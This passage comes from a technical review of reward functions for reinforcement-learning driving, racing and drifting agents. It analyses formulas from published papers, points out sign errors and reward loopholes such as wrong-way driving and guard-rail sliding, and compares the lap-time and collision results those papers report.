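If the units are metres and radians, the heading penalty reaches its maximum of 12.5 at about 29 degrees. The offset penalty has a maximum of 22.5. Other terms reward progress along the route and penalise sideways speed, so a car past both limits still gets some guidance.

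### When a factor turns negative

Reward 5 has a different problem at high speed. Above 25 km/h, the speed factor is negative. Multiplying a negative number by a smaller positive one brings it closer to zero, so poor alignment reduces the penalty. For a centred car at 30 km/h, where the speed factor is −1, the formulas give:

| Heading error | Sum (Reward 4) | Product (Reward 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −1 |
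| 10° | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20° | 0 | 0 |

Driving off centre also reduces the penalty. At 30 km/h, a car aligned with the road earns −0.5 when it is 1.5 m off centre and −1 when it is on the centre line. Slowing down is still the better response, since the reward becomes positive below 25 km/h. But this car has no brake and may take a while to slow down on a descent, whereas it can turn away from the road's direction almost at once.

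Vergara did not observe this loophole. On descents, the agent trained on the sum swung left and right, perhaps to lose speed, while the agent trained on the product held its speed and steering better. He attributed the improvement to the negative reward for speeding. Under the sum, a straight and centred car still earns a positive reward until it reaches 35 km/h, so the sum deters speeding less.

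Two negative factors would be worse, because their product is positive. At 30 km/h and 4.5 m off centre, a car aligned with the lane would earn −1 × −0.5 × 1 = +0.5. Vergara's agent could not earn this reward, because the drive ends at 3 m off centre. Anyone who reuses the formula with a looser termination rule would have to keep the centring factor from falling below zero.

Clipping the speed factor at zero would remove the sign error, but the reward would then be the same at 26 km/h as at 40 km/h. It is safer to keep all the factors positive and subtract penalties separately. *CaRL*, for example, multiplies progress along the route by a set of penalty factors, then subtracts 1 for the most serious failures, which are collisions and running red lights.

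### The product in CuRLA

*CuRLA* (Uppuluri, Patel and colleagues, 2025) built on Vergara's agent and lap. It kept his product, including the 20-degree limit, but changed the speed factor and added a collision penalty outside the product. Its version of the original reward gave the full reward for speed from 15 to 60 km/h, while Vergara's range stopped at 20 km/h.

Within so wide a band, the agent had no reason to drive faster than 15 km/h, and slow driving made it easier to stay centred and aligned. Uppuluri and colleagues therefore replaced the flat band with a rising line, so that only 60 km/h earns full pay. Their equation for the new speed factor is

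- below 15 km/h: 0.5 × v ÷ 15
- from 15 to 60 km/h: 1 − (60 − v) ÷ 45
- from 60 to 105 km/h: (105 − v) ÷ 45

In the printed equation, this factor rises to 0.5 just below 15 km/h, drops to zero at 15 km/h, and does not return to 0.5 until 37.5 km/h. A car would earn about three times as much just under 15 km/h as at 22 km/h. The paper's graph marks 0.5 at 15 km/h, which suggests the intended line rises from 0.5 to 1 without a drop. The trained agent averaged 22 km/h, which fits the graph better than the equation, but the paper does not say which version the code used.

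The collision penalty depends on the intensity of the impact, I, which CARLA reports:

Collision penalty = max(−1, −log₁₀(max(1, I)))

The collision penalty reaches −1 at an intensity of 10 and grows no further, so a crash a hundred times as hard receives the same penalty. A collision ends the drive only if it leaves the car almost stationary. An impact that registers in a single step therefore reduces the total reward by at most the amount earned in one step of perfect driving, plus whatever the car loses by being knocked off course.

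The full method also trained the agent in stages. The agent drove on empty roads for the first 1,500 of its 3,500 training drives, and then the researchers introduced traffic and the collision penalty together. A second agent had the new reward but drove in traffic from the start.

| Agent | Laps in training | Average speed in training | Laps in tests | Average speed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
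| Original product | about 1.5 | 14 km/h | 0.3 | 4 km/h |
| New reward, traffic from the start | about 1.25 | 20 km/h | 0.25 | 5 km/h |
| New reward, traffic added later | about 1.5 | 22 km/h | 0.3 | 6 km/h |

The new reward made the agents faster, as intended. Most of the gain appeared even without the staged traffic. None of the agents came close to the 60 km/h target. The paper gives no collision rates, so it does not show whether the collision penalty made driving safer.

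The test figures are hard to interpret because the paper smoothed all its curves with a factor of 0.999 and tested each agent only about 350 times, once every ten training drives. If this was ordinary exponential smoothing, the first test still counts at least 70 per cent as much as the last one. The low values may therefore reflect the agents early in training more than the finished ones.

### Dividing by the offset

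A reward can also combine its terms by division. Dong, Datema and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Training and Evaluation on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*, wanted an agent that would return to the road after driving off it. They used

R = cos(heading error) × speed ÷ (20 × max(1, offset))

with a flat −10 for a crash. The cosine turns the car's speed into its speed along the road, and dividing by the offset reduces the reward for driving far from the lane.

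Without the max(1, …), the reward would rise sharply near the centre line. At 10 m/s, a car aligned with the lane would earn 5 at an offset of 10 cm and 50 at 1 cm, so a tiny gain in position would outweigh any gain in speed. At exactly zero, the formula would be undefined. The floor prevents this, but it also means that offset has no effect on the reward within 1 m of the centre. A car could weave gently within that range, and the cosine term would barely reduce its reward.

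Farther out, the reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The same car earns 0.5 at 1 m, 0.25 at 2 m and 0.125 at 4 m. Unlike Vergara's centring factor, the reward never reaches zero, so a car well off the road still earns more by moving closer. The car can also turn 30 degrees towards the road and keep most of its reward, since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87.

This formula also has a sign error. When the heading error exceeds 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, so dividing by a larger offset shrinks the penalty. A car driving the wrong way at 10 m/s gets a reward of −0.5 on the centre line and −0.125 when it is 4 m away from it.

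Dong and colleagues compared their reward with the simulator's built-in one on three tasks, using two learning algorithms, DQN and TRPO. For each combination, they trained ten agents and tested each ten times.

| Task and algorithm | Time in lane, built-in → new | Collision rate, built-in → new |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, DQN | 38% → 78% | 71% → 68% |
| Roundabout, TRPO | 34% → 69% | 51% → 62% |
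| Intersection, DQN | 98.8% → 99.9% | 38% → 49% |
| Intersection, TRPO | 99.9% → nearly 100% | 33% → 19% |
| Racetrack, DQN | 23% → 99% | 13% → 84% |
| Racetrack, TRPO | 94% → 99% | 74% → 29% |

The new reward increased the time spent in the lane in all six comparisons, but collisions rose in three of them. In the most extreme case, DQN on the racetrack, time in the lane rose from less than a quarter to almost all of it, and the collision rate rose from 13 to 84 per cent. A likely reason is that agents on the road meet other cars that they would not meet on the grass. The formula rewards being in the lane, but only its crash penalty accounts for traffic.

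## Rewarding progress or the centre line in racing

Lap time is easy to measure, so racing is a good way to test how much a centre-line penalty slows an agent. The fastest path round a track is seldom down the middle. Drivers usually enter a bend from the outside, cut across to the inside and run wide again as they exit, because the gentler curve lets them go faster. They call this path the racing line.

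A lap time is known only once per lap, so designers reward progress along the track at every step, and some also penalise distance from the centre line.

### From single steps to a whole lap

Let s be the distance around the track, measured along the centre line. A progress reward equals the change in s at each step, and over n steps these changes add up to the distance covered:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

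Speed times the cosine of the course error gives nearly the same total. Suppose a car moves at speed v and its course differs from the road's direction by an angle χ. In a step of Δt seconds, it moves v × cos χ × Δt along the road and v × sin χ × Δt across it. On a straight, the movement along the road exactly equals the change in s.

In a bend, a car that is d metres inside the centre line follows a smaller circle, so it gains more centre-line distance for each metre it drives. If the centre line has radius r,

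change in s = v × cos χ × Δt ÷ (1 − d ÷ r)

A car driving 2 m inside the centre line of a bend with a 20 m radius gains 10 m of progress along that line for every 9 m it drives. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes this effect, which makes a progress reward favour shorter paths through corners. A reward equal to speed times the cosine of the heading error does not give this bonus.

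Many papers also use the heading error instead of the course error in the cosine. The two angles are equal only when the car isn't sliding. A car that drifts straight along the road with 20 degrees of sideslip makes full progress but loses 6 per cent of the reward.

Neither total depends directly on how long the lap takes. The rewards over a completed lap add up to the length of the track, whether the lap takes one minute or two. Driving faster increases the total reward only if the drive continues past the finish line, so that a faster car covers more ground in the same time, or if discounting gives early metres more weight than late ones.

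*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) derives the progress reward from a display that shows racing drivers how much time they have gained or lost against a reference lap. If the reference lap follows the centre line at constant speed, the change in the displayed time over one time step depends only on the car's progress.

### Sliding along the guard rail

In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained agents in the rally game WRC6. Each agent received a small front-camera image and its own speed, and controlled steering, throttle, brake and handbrake. The researchers compared four rewards built from the speed v, the heading error α, the distance d from the middle of the road and the road width w.

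| Version | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Speed along the road | v × cos α |
| Distance | v × (cos α − d) |
| Margin | v × (cos α − max(d − w/2, 0)) |
| Sigmoid | v × (cos α − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4(d − w/2)))) |

The speed-only version, which came from earlier work by Mnih and colleagues, did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. A rail runs parallel to the road, so a car scraping along it has almost no heading error and earns nearly the full reward for its speed. None of the four formulas penalises a collision directly, so a collision reduces the agent's reward only by slowing the car.

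On a single track, the agent with the speed-only reward hit something 9.2 times per kilometre and averaged 106.3 km/h. With the distance penalty, it had 75 per cent fewer hits (2.3 per kilometre) and was 14 per cent slower (91.4 km/h).

The margin and sigmoid versions also reduced hits substantially, and all three learned faster than the speed-only version. The margin version has no penalty until the car leaves the road, so some of the improvement came without any incentive to drive in the middle. It performed worst of the three, probably because its flat stretch suits gradient-based training less well, according to the paper.

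Jaritz and colleagues trained their main agent with the distance penalty on 29.6 km of snow, mountain and coast roads. It averaged 73 km/h with 5.4 hits per kilometre and learned to drift using the handbrake, but it did not take turns on the inside. The researchers attribute this to a lack of anticipation and to the car always trying to stay in the centre.

### One bend, three lines

A calculation shows how strongly the distance penalty favours the centre. A road 6 m wide has a 90-degree bend with a centre-line radius of 20 m, and the car can safely run up to 2 m either side of that line. Grip limits sideways acceleration to 5 m/s², so the car can take a 20 m curve at 10 m/s and a curve of larger radius faster.

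The racing line here is a single arc of 31.7 m radius. It starts on the outside 9.7 m before the bend, touches the inside halfway round and ends on the outside 9.7 m after the bend. For simplicity, each car holds a constant speed over this stretch and does not slide. The variable d is in metres.

| | Centre line | Inside line | Racing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 50.7 m | 47.6 m | 49.7 m |
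| Speed | 10.0 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| Time | 5.07 s | 5.02 s | 3.95 s |
| Centre-line progress, per second | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| v × cos α, per second | 10.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| v × (cos α − d), per second | 10.0 | −9.5 | −4.2 |

The racing line is 1 m shorter than the centre line and saves more than a second. The progress reward and the speed-times-cosine reward both rank it first. Under the distance penalty, it earns less than standing still, which earns zero. Staying on the inside all the way round is even shorter but barely saves time, because the tighter curve forces the car to slow down.

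The weight on offset determines which line earns the most reward. In this bend, the racing line beats the centre line only if the penalty per metre of offset is less than about 14 per cent of the car's speed. The distance version deducts 100 per cent per metre, so the centre line earns more. The sigmoid version deducts under 2 per cent even at 2 m from the centre, and the margin version deducts nothing while the car is on the road, so the racing line earns the most under both.

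### Progress, position or steering

Evans, a researcher at Stellenbosch University, and two colleagues compared several racing rewards under the same training conditions. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, used a simulated model car about a tenth of full size. Every agent received 1 for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing. During the lap it received one of these rewards:

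- none
- progress: 0.5 × (distance gained ÷ track length)
- cross-track and heading: 0.04 × (speed ÷ top speed) × cos(heading error) − 0.004 × (offset ÷ track width)
- minimum steering: −0.01 × (steering angle ÷ maximum angle)

The researchers measured progress along the centre line and offset from it in one version of the reward. In another, they replaced the centre line with a precalculated path of minimum curvature, which is close to the racing line. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on a track with three or four randomly placed obstacles, then drove 1,000 test laps with obstacles. The researchers also timed the agents on an empty track.

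| Reward during the lap | Lap time, empty track | Lap time, obstacles | Laps completed, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Progress, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Progress, minimum curvature | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Cross-track and heading, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Cross-track and heading, minimum curvature | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Minimum steering | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

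With obstacles, the cross-track and heading reward gave the quickest laps. Measuring it from the minimum-curvature path saved 0.6 seconds compared with the centre line, but the agent failed to finish 5.7 per cent of laps instead of 0.1 per cent. (The paper's text attributes the 99.9 per cent to the centre-line progress reward, so the safety comparison is uncertain.)

The results do not settle which line is the better reference. On the empty track, moving from the centre line to the minimum-curvature path made the cross-track agent a second faster and the progress agent 1.1 seconds slower. The paper seems to report one agent per reward, and chance differences between training runs could be as large as these gaps.

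The networks also had little influence on the racing line or the choice of speed, because a conventional path follower drove the car along the minimum-curvature path and the network only corrected its steering. On the empty track, the follower alone lapped in 7.2 seconds, faster than with any of the networks. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well each reward trained the network to avoid obstacles without interfering with a controller that was already fast.

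Evans and colleagues suggest that the agent trained on the progress reward was slower because the reward contains the car's position but not its velocity. But the formula rewards progress per fixed time step, which is proportional to speed along the track. A completed lap earns a total of 0.5 whether it takes 8 seconds or 11, so only discounting favours the quicker lap. The offset penalty applies at every step, which gives the agent another reason to finish early.

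The researchers hoped the minimum-steering reward would produce paths of minimum curvature, but the car stayed in the middle of the track and took long routes through corners. As in the lane-change experiment, an absolute penalty gives little reason to spread the steering out, because at a given speed a curve half as tight needs about half the steering angle for twice as long. Planners that calculate minimum-curvature paths square the curvature, which favours the gentler curve.

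### Learning with little practice

The main argument for line terms is that they help agents learn. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024) trained agents to choose speed and steering using only laser scans and the car's current speed. They trained three agents for each reward on each track, each for just 50,000 steps.

By the end of training, agents with a progress reward covered about 50 per cent of a lap on average before crashing. With the cross-track and heading reward, which penalises distance from the centre line, they covered around 70 per cent. Agents rewarded for choosing the same speed and steering as a conventional planner on the racing line reached around 90 per cent in only 15,000 steps.

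Remonda, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data*, found a larger effect in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. Their reward was

R = v × (1 − c × distance from a reference path)

with a small constant c. The path came from the game and was the same for every car, so it was not optimal for any particular one. With it, an agent that learned from scratch lapped the Barcelona track in 97.67 seconds in a Formula 3 car. Without it, the agent never completed a lap.

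Human driving data could partly replace the path. An agent that also trained on recorded human laps finished in 97.54 seconds with the path and 99.80 seconds without it. The gap may not be due to the reward alone, because the agents also receive their distance from the path as a measurement.

Penalising distance from a reference line can improve even an agent that already races well. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a detailed simulation of a Lexus racing car at Fuji Speedway. Their basic reward was progress along the centre line, with penalties for leaving the track, tyre slip and abrupt control. The average lap was 96.69 seconds. Adding a squared penalty for leaving a professional driver's average path, weighted more heavily where that driver was consistent, cut the average to 96.42 seconds. The difference was several times the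 variation between the four training runs.

The extra term, a penalty for leaving a fast human driver's path, could only subtract reward, and driving fast was already the aim, so the basic agents had evidently not found the best line. Subosits and colleagues conclude that the human drove a slightly better line than the agent found alone, and suggest using the term as reward shaping. A penalty for leaving the centre line would instead have pulled the car away from the human's path. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns that a designer may notice that shaping speeds up learning but miss that it lowers the best performance the agent can reach.

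### Racing on progress alone

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for progress along the centre line and penalised them for hitting walls. Without a planned path or human data, the agents beat the best known human lap times in all three test settings after less than 73 hours of training. Their paths resembled those of the best players.

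The wall penalty in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport* follows the same design and grows with the square of the car's speed. The paper includes it because otherwise the agent could save time by hitting walls, much as the rally car did. The penalty directly discourages hitting the guard rail and leaves the car free to use the whole track. GT Sophy, a later Gran Turismo agent, also had no centre-line penalty, according to its reward terms listed in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025).

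The same approach has worked on a physical model car. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) gave an agent +1 for each metre of progress along the centre line and −1 for crossing the track boundary. The agent trained in simulation for 120 million steps, then drove 20 laps of a 17 m track. They compared it with a human who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars and with a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead.

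| Driver | Fastest valid lap | Average lap | Overrun per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 5.56 s | 5.77 s | 0.0022 m·s |
| Predictive controller | 5.64 s | 5.80 s | 0.0008 m·s |
| Human | 5.85 s | 5.94 s | 0.0197 m·s |

The last column multiplies the distance beyond the boundary by the time spent there. The agent trained for 2,400 times as many steps as the agents in the 2024 comparison, and it also received its offset, its heading error and the shape of the track ahead. Either advantage could explain why rewarding progress alone was enough.

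Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, likewise trained a simulated agent with a progress reward and a boundary penalty, for 120 million steps. The agent learned to drift through corners, although the reward had no term for drifting. After further training on regaining control, it recovered from 109 of 294 spins and slides, against 38 for a standard controller that steers by heading error and offset. That controller could not vary its speed, so the gap is not a fair measure of the two ways of scoring position.

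The other argument for a centre-line term is that racing close to the edge leaves little room for error. Czechmanowski and colleagues tested a variant of their agent that set wheel speed directly. It performed similarly in simulation, but on the real car it often ran more than 20 cm beyond the boundary and could not complete ten laps without crashing. They solved the problem without changing the reward, by having the agent control changes in wheel speed instead.

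A centre-line penalty does not guarantee a safe margin. In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) trained agents with a range of speed limits, rewarding them for speed times the cosine of heading error, minus offset from the centre line. With a limit of 4 m/s the agents finished every lap on the test track, but with a limit of 8 m/s they finished none. They drove near top speed even into corners, and with a limit of 6 m/s their sideslip reached more than 30 degrees. The simulator's tyre model is accurate only up to about 8 degrees of sideslip, so the agents relied on grip that a real car might not have. Agents rewarded for matching a racing-line planner slowed down for corners and finished 40 per cent of laps with the 8 m/s limit.

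Recent papers still use both the centre line and the racing line. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) takes its centre-line reward from the rally paper and adds rewards for overtaking. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) scores distance, heading and speed against a computed racing line, so the agent can take the inside of a bend without losing reward for leaving the centre.

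## Exponential penalties in a drifting controller

Copying a drift, unlike copying a racing line, means matching the car's angle as well as its path. A drifting driver deliberately breaks the tyres' grip so that the car slides through the bend with its nose turned well into the corner, and often steers against the turn to stop the car from spinning. In *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Mei and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to drift in CARLA by comparing it with recordings of a human driver. Their reward scores offset, heading and sideslip with exponential functions, adds the three scores and multiplies the sum by speed.

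### A human drive as the reference

An experienced driver first took the simulated car round seven tracks while the researchers recorded its position and sideslip. The reference path is the line the human drove, not the lane centre, so an agent that cuts a corner exactly as the human did has no cross-track error.

The agent controlled steering and throttle and learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that needs no equations for the car's motion. According to the researchers' code repository, the agent trained on one track, then on five others, and a seventh was for testing. Orgován, Bécsi and Aradi reused the tracks in *Autonomous Drifting Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and describe them as increasingly difficult, with longer laps and sharper corners. The first is 1.2 km long and the fifth 3.0 km.

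The reward compares the agent's position and sideslip with the recording, but not its speed. An agent that drives faster than the human did, with the same errors, earns more reward.

### From offset to desired heading

Suppose the desired heading were always the direction of the path. A car driving parallel to the path but 5 m away would then have no heading error, and it would lose heading reward as soon as it turned back. Cai and colleagues avoided this with a vector field, which assigns a desired direction to every position on and around the path. Nelson, Barber and colleagues (2007), in *Vector Field Path Following for Miniature Air Vehicles*, had developed the method for small aircraft. In the drifting controller, the field turns the offset into an angle towards the path:

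Desired angle = 90° × (2/π) × arctan(0.1 × offset in metres)

On the path the angle is zero, so the car should point along it. The angle is 5.7 degrees at an offset of 1 m and 45 degrees at 10 m. Very far away it approaches 90 degrees, where the car should point straight at the path. *Switched Vector Field-based Guidance for General Reference Path Following in Planar Environment* (2024) also uses an arctangent field, with an adjustable maximum angle.

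When the maximum is 90 degrees, the factor 90 × 2/π only converts radians to degrees, so the desired angle is the one whose tangent is the offset divided by 10 m. On a straight, the car therefore aims at the point on the path 10 m ahead. A car that starts 5 m from the path and follows the field is still 1.8 m off after 10 m of road and 0.7 m off after 20 m.

At high speed, a car may be unable to follow the field exactly. Shivam, Paiva and colleagues (2026) show in *Direct Vector Field Guidance for Path Following* that an arctangent field requires a peak turn rate of 0.385 times the constant inside the arctangent times the speed. With the constant of 0.1 per metre and a speed of 20 m/s, the peak is 0.77 radians (44 degrees) per second, at an offset of 7 m. Turning that fast would take a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², about one and a half times gravity. At an offset of 1 m, the car would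 need only about 4 m/s², so the problem arises at large offsets. Shivam and colleagues also compared four kinds of field in simulation, and the arctangent needed the least steering effort.

### Three exponential scores

| Partial reward | Formula | Halves with every further |
|---|---|---|
| Position | e^(−0.5 × offset in metres) | 1.4 m |
| Heading | e^(−0.1 × heading error in degrees) | 6.9° |
| Slip | e^(−0.1 × slip error in degrees) | 6.9° |

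The heading error is the difference between the car's heading and the direction the field asks for. The slip error is the difference between the car's sideslip and the human's at that point of the track. Each partial reward is 1 when its error is zero. The two angle formulas hold up to 90 degrees, where the score changes sign with a small jump, and it reaches −1 at 180 degrees. The full reward is

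R = speed × (40 × position + 40 × heading + 20 × slip)

Cai and colleagues tried four sets of weights before settling on 40, 40 and 20. They halved the reward below 6 m/s to discourage slow driving.

An exponential penalty is steepest at zero error, so near the path it behaves like an absolute penalty and rewards the car for correcting small errors. A car that weaves 0.2 m to either side every 20 m, as in the earlier example, would lose about 11 per cent of this reward. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* instead scores errors with Gaussian curves, which also fall towards zero for large errors but are flat near zero error, like a squared penalty.

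Far from the path, the exponential flattens out. Moving from 1 m off to the path itself raises the position score by 15.7 points, but moving from 10 m to 9 m raises it by less than 0.2. The position score alone would give a distant car almost no reason to come back. The vector field supplies that reason through the heading score, as a calculation shows for a car with no slip error:

| Offset | Desired angle towards the path | Points if parallel to the path | Points if following the field |
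|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0° | 100 | 100 |
| 1 m | 5.7° | 67 | 84 |
| 2 m | 11.3° | 48 | 75 |
| 5 m | 26.6° | 26 | 63 |
| 10 m | 45° | 21 | 60 |

The reward is the number of points times the car's speed. A car 10 m from the path almost triples its reward by turning towards the path, before it gets any closer. The multiplier is total speed, not speed along the road, so driving diagonally does not reduce it.

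### Four states, calculated

The next figures also come from the formula, not from observing trained agents, and assume a straight stretch where the human's car did not slide.

| State | Position | Heading | Slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the reference perfectly | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Driving parallel to it, 1 m off | 24.3 | 22.6 | 20 | 66.9 |
| Driving the wrong way on the line | 40 | −40 | 20 | 20 |
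| Spun round and sliding backwards along the line | 40 | −40 | −20 | −20 |

At 10 m/s, a car that tracks the line perfectly earns a reward of 1,000 per step. A car 1 m off the line has to drive 1.5 times as fast to earn the same reward, which few corners allow because grip limits speed. Smaller deviations are more realistic, since a car 22 cm off the line has to drive only 10 per cent faster.

This makes the reward fairly tolerant of a different line. A car that is 1 m off the middle and parallel to the road keeps two-thirds of its reward here, whereas it earns nothing at any speed under the rally reward of speed times (cos α − d), with d in metres.

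The wrong-way car earns 20 times its speed because the terms are added. Its perfect position score cancels the heading penalty, and it gets the full slip score because it isn't sliding. At 30 m/s it earns as much as a car that tracks the reference perfectly at 6 m/s. A progress reward would be negative, since the car moves the wrong way along the reference at every step.

The reward also gives the wrong-way car little incentive to move sideways. At 1 m off the line, still pointing straight back along the road, it earns 24.3 − 22.6 + 20 = 21.7 points, slightly more than on the line, because the heading penalty shrinks by a little more than the position score does. The penalty shrinks because the field's target direction at that offset is 5.7 degrees away from the path's, which makes the heading error 174.3 degrees instead of 180.

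Multiplying the three scores would make the wrong-way total negative, since 1 × −1 × 1 = −1. But it would also give the spun car full marks, since its two negative scores would cancel (1 × −1 × −1 = 1). Two negative factors could cancel in Vergara's product too. Keeping the sum and replacing plain speed with speed along the path would make the wrong-way reward negative, but it would also turn the perfect position score into a penalty for a car going backwards along the route. A separate penalty for driving the wrong way would be simpler.

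Driving the wrong way is still far from the best policy under the formula, because it earns a fifth of what correct driving earns at the same speed. The starting position also matters, because an agent that starts on the path and facing along it would have to turn round first and would lose reward while turning. If the agent has just spun and already faces the wrong way, it gives up less reward by continuing.

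### When halving softens the penalty

The spun car in the last row moves along the route in reverse, so its sideslip is 180 degrees. At 7 m/s its reward is −140 per step. At 5 m/s the sum is −100, but the rule meant to punish slow driving halves this to −50, which makes the penalty smaller.

| Speed | Perfect tracking | Spun and sliding backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 700 | −140 |
| 6 m/s | 600 | −120 |
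| 5 m/s | 250 | −50 |
| 4 m/s | 200 | −40 |

The speed multiplier has the same effect at any speed, because when the total is negative, a slower car is penalized less. This may do no harm in a spin, where slowing down is usually sensible. The rule's weakness is that its effect depends on the sign of the total. Subtracting a fixed amount below 6 m/s would discourage slow driving whether the total was positive or negative.

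The sign can also depend on how the program computes sideslip. Orgován and colleagues give it as the arctangent of sideways speed divided by forward speed, which always lies between −90 and 90 degrees and is zero for a car sliding straight backwards. With that formula, the spun car would have no slip error and earn +20 points instead of −20. A two-argument arctangent, which uses the signs of both speeds, gives the correct 180 degrees.

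Two limits outside the reward also shape what agents do. The throttle cannot drop below 60 per cent, so an agent cannot crawl along the line to collect a steady reward or stop after a spin. The drive also ends when the car is more than 15 m from the reference path. That limit is loose, since a car driving parallel to the path just inside it earns about 20 points, the same as the wrong-way car on the line. But most states earn a positive reward, so an agent loses further reward when the drive ends. Even with both limits, an agent that Cai and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, DDPG, went round in circles near the start.

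### Pointing one way and moving another

The heading and slip scores can conflict in a bend. Nelson and colleagues' field gives a desired course, but the drifting reward compares that course with the car's heading, which in a drift differs from the car's actual course by the sideslip angle.

When the desired heading is taken from the direction of the path, a car that perfectly copies the human's 25-degree slide moves along the path but points 25 degrees away from it. It earns 40 for position, 20 for slip and only 3.3 for heading, or 63.3 in total. A car that grips the road and points along the path earns 40 for position, 1.6 for slip and 40 for heading, or 81.6 in total. The drifting car would have to be 29 per cent faster to earn as much.

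A compromise between the two targets scores worse than meeting either one exactly. A car with 12.5 degrees of sideslip misses both by 12.5 degrees and earns only 57.2, because exponential scores fall steeply at first. The conflict would disappear if the desired heading came from the human's recorded heading, or if the reward compared the field with the car's course.

The trained agents still slid. A likely reason is that at 60 per cent throttle or more, a car reaches many corners too fast to get round without sliding. The formula's higher reward for gripping than for sliding at the same speed matters little in those corners.

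### On a track it had not seen

Cai and colleagues tested the finished agent on the seventh track. They compared its lap time with those of a human who drifted and a human who drove cautiously.

| Driver | Lap time |
|---|---|
| Human, drifting | 141.69 s |
| SAC agent | 143.42 s |
| Human, cautious | 160.53 s |

The agent was 1.2 per cent slower than the drifting human and 11 per cent quicker than the cautious one. It had never trained on this track, but it had a reference to follow because the human had also recorded the test track. The result shows that the agent could follow a new reference at nearly human speed, but not that it could find a fast line for itself.

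Later measurements give an idea of how much the car slid under Cai's controller. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum reinforcement learning-based drifting along a general path for autonomous vehicles*, ran the controller in CARLA on another track and compared it with their own agent, which did not need recorded vehicle states. Their figures are averages over ten runs with a 1.8-tonne car and CARLA's default tyre friction.

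| | Cai's agent | Yu's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 74.9 km/h | 76.7 km/h |
| Top speed | 97.8 km/h | 104.9 km/h |
| Largest sideslip | 25.8° | 20.5° |
| Average sideslip in sharp corners | 9.7° | 7.8° |
| Average sideslip on straights | 3.4° | 2.7° |
| Short-term variation in steering | 0.102 | 0.030 |

Cai's agent slid more in corners, as a drifting controller should, but it also slid more on straights, and its steering varied over three times as much. With less tyre friction, its average sideslip in sharp corners rose to 11.3 degrees. Yu and colleagues did not compare the two agents' tracking errors because the agents followed different reference paths, so the table has no offsets.

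The rougher steering is hard to attribute to the exponential penalties, because Yu's reward also scores offset and heading with exponentials. It differs mainly in adding a speed score instead of multiplying by speed, and in rewarding sliding only in bends. Yu and colleagues also smoothed the agent's commands with a filter, because without one the car often swayed from side to side. They also used a different learning algorithm and trained in three stages, beginning with slow driving. Any of these differences could explain the rougher steering.

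Because Yu's formula adds the speed score, a stationary car that is on the path and pointing along it still earns the full position and heading scores. The same minimum throttle of 60 per cent prevents the agent from exploiting this. Yu's heading score also never turns negative, so a car driving the wrong way along the path earns the full position and speed scores with no penalty for its heading. Both points are calculated from the formula, and the paper reports neither behaviour.

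Orgován and colleagues make a more basic objection that Cai's agent does not really drift. It drove two front-wheel-drive cars and an all-wheel-drive truck. In their view, these vehicles only corner fast while the whole vehicle slides, whereas in a true drift the rear slides under power from the rear wheels. The objection concerns the vehicles more than the reward, since the formula scores sideslip the same way whichever wheels are driven. But it does limit what can be concluded from the lap times about drifting in the strict sense.

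All these tests took place in simulation. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, later ran a learned drifting controller on a real one-tenth-scale car with separate motor control for each wheel. They varied the simulated car's physical properties during training so the controller would cope with differences between simulation and reality. The real car held a drift in a circle, switched direction and followed a path of varying curvature.

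### What the slip reference contributed

To test whether the reward should include sideslip, Cai and colleagues trained another agent with no slip term in its reward and no slip information in its input. They compared the two agents on the first training track.

| | With slip | Without slip |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 11.03 h | 23.47 h |
| Average heading error in corners | 6.0° | 15.9° |

The agent without slip took more than twice as long to train and pointed much further from the desired heading in corners. This is good evidence that slip helped, but not that the slip term in the reward did. An agent that knows its sideslip can tell which way the car is moving as well as which way it points, and that information alone could have produced the improvement. Training an agent with the slip information but without the reward term would have separated the two effects.

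The slip term may have halved the training time, but it also rewards driving the wrong way. By calculation, removing it closes this loophole, because without the 20 points for slip, a car driving the wrong way on the line earns 40 − 40 = 0 at any speed.

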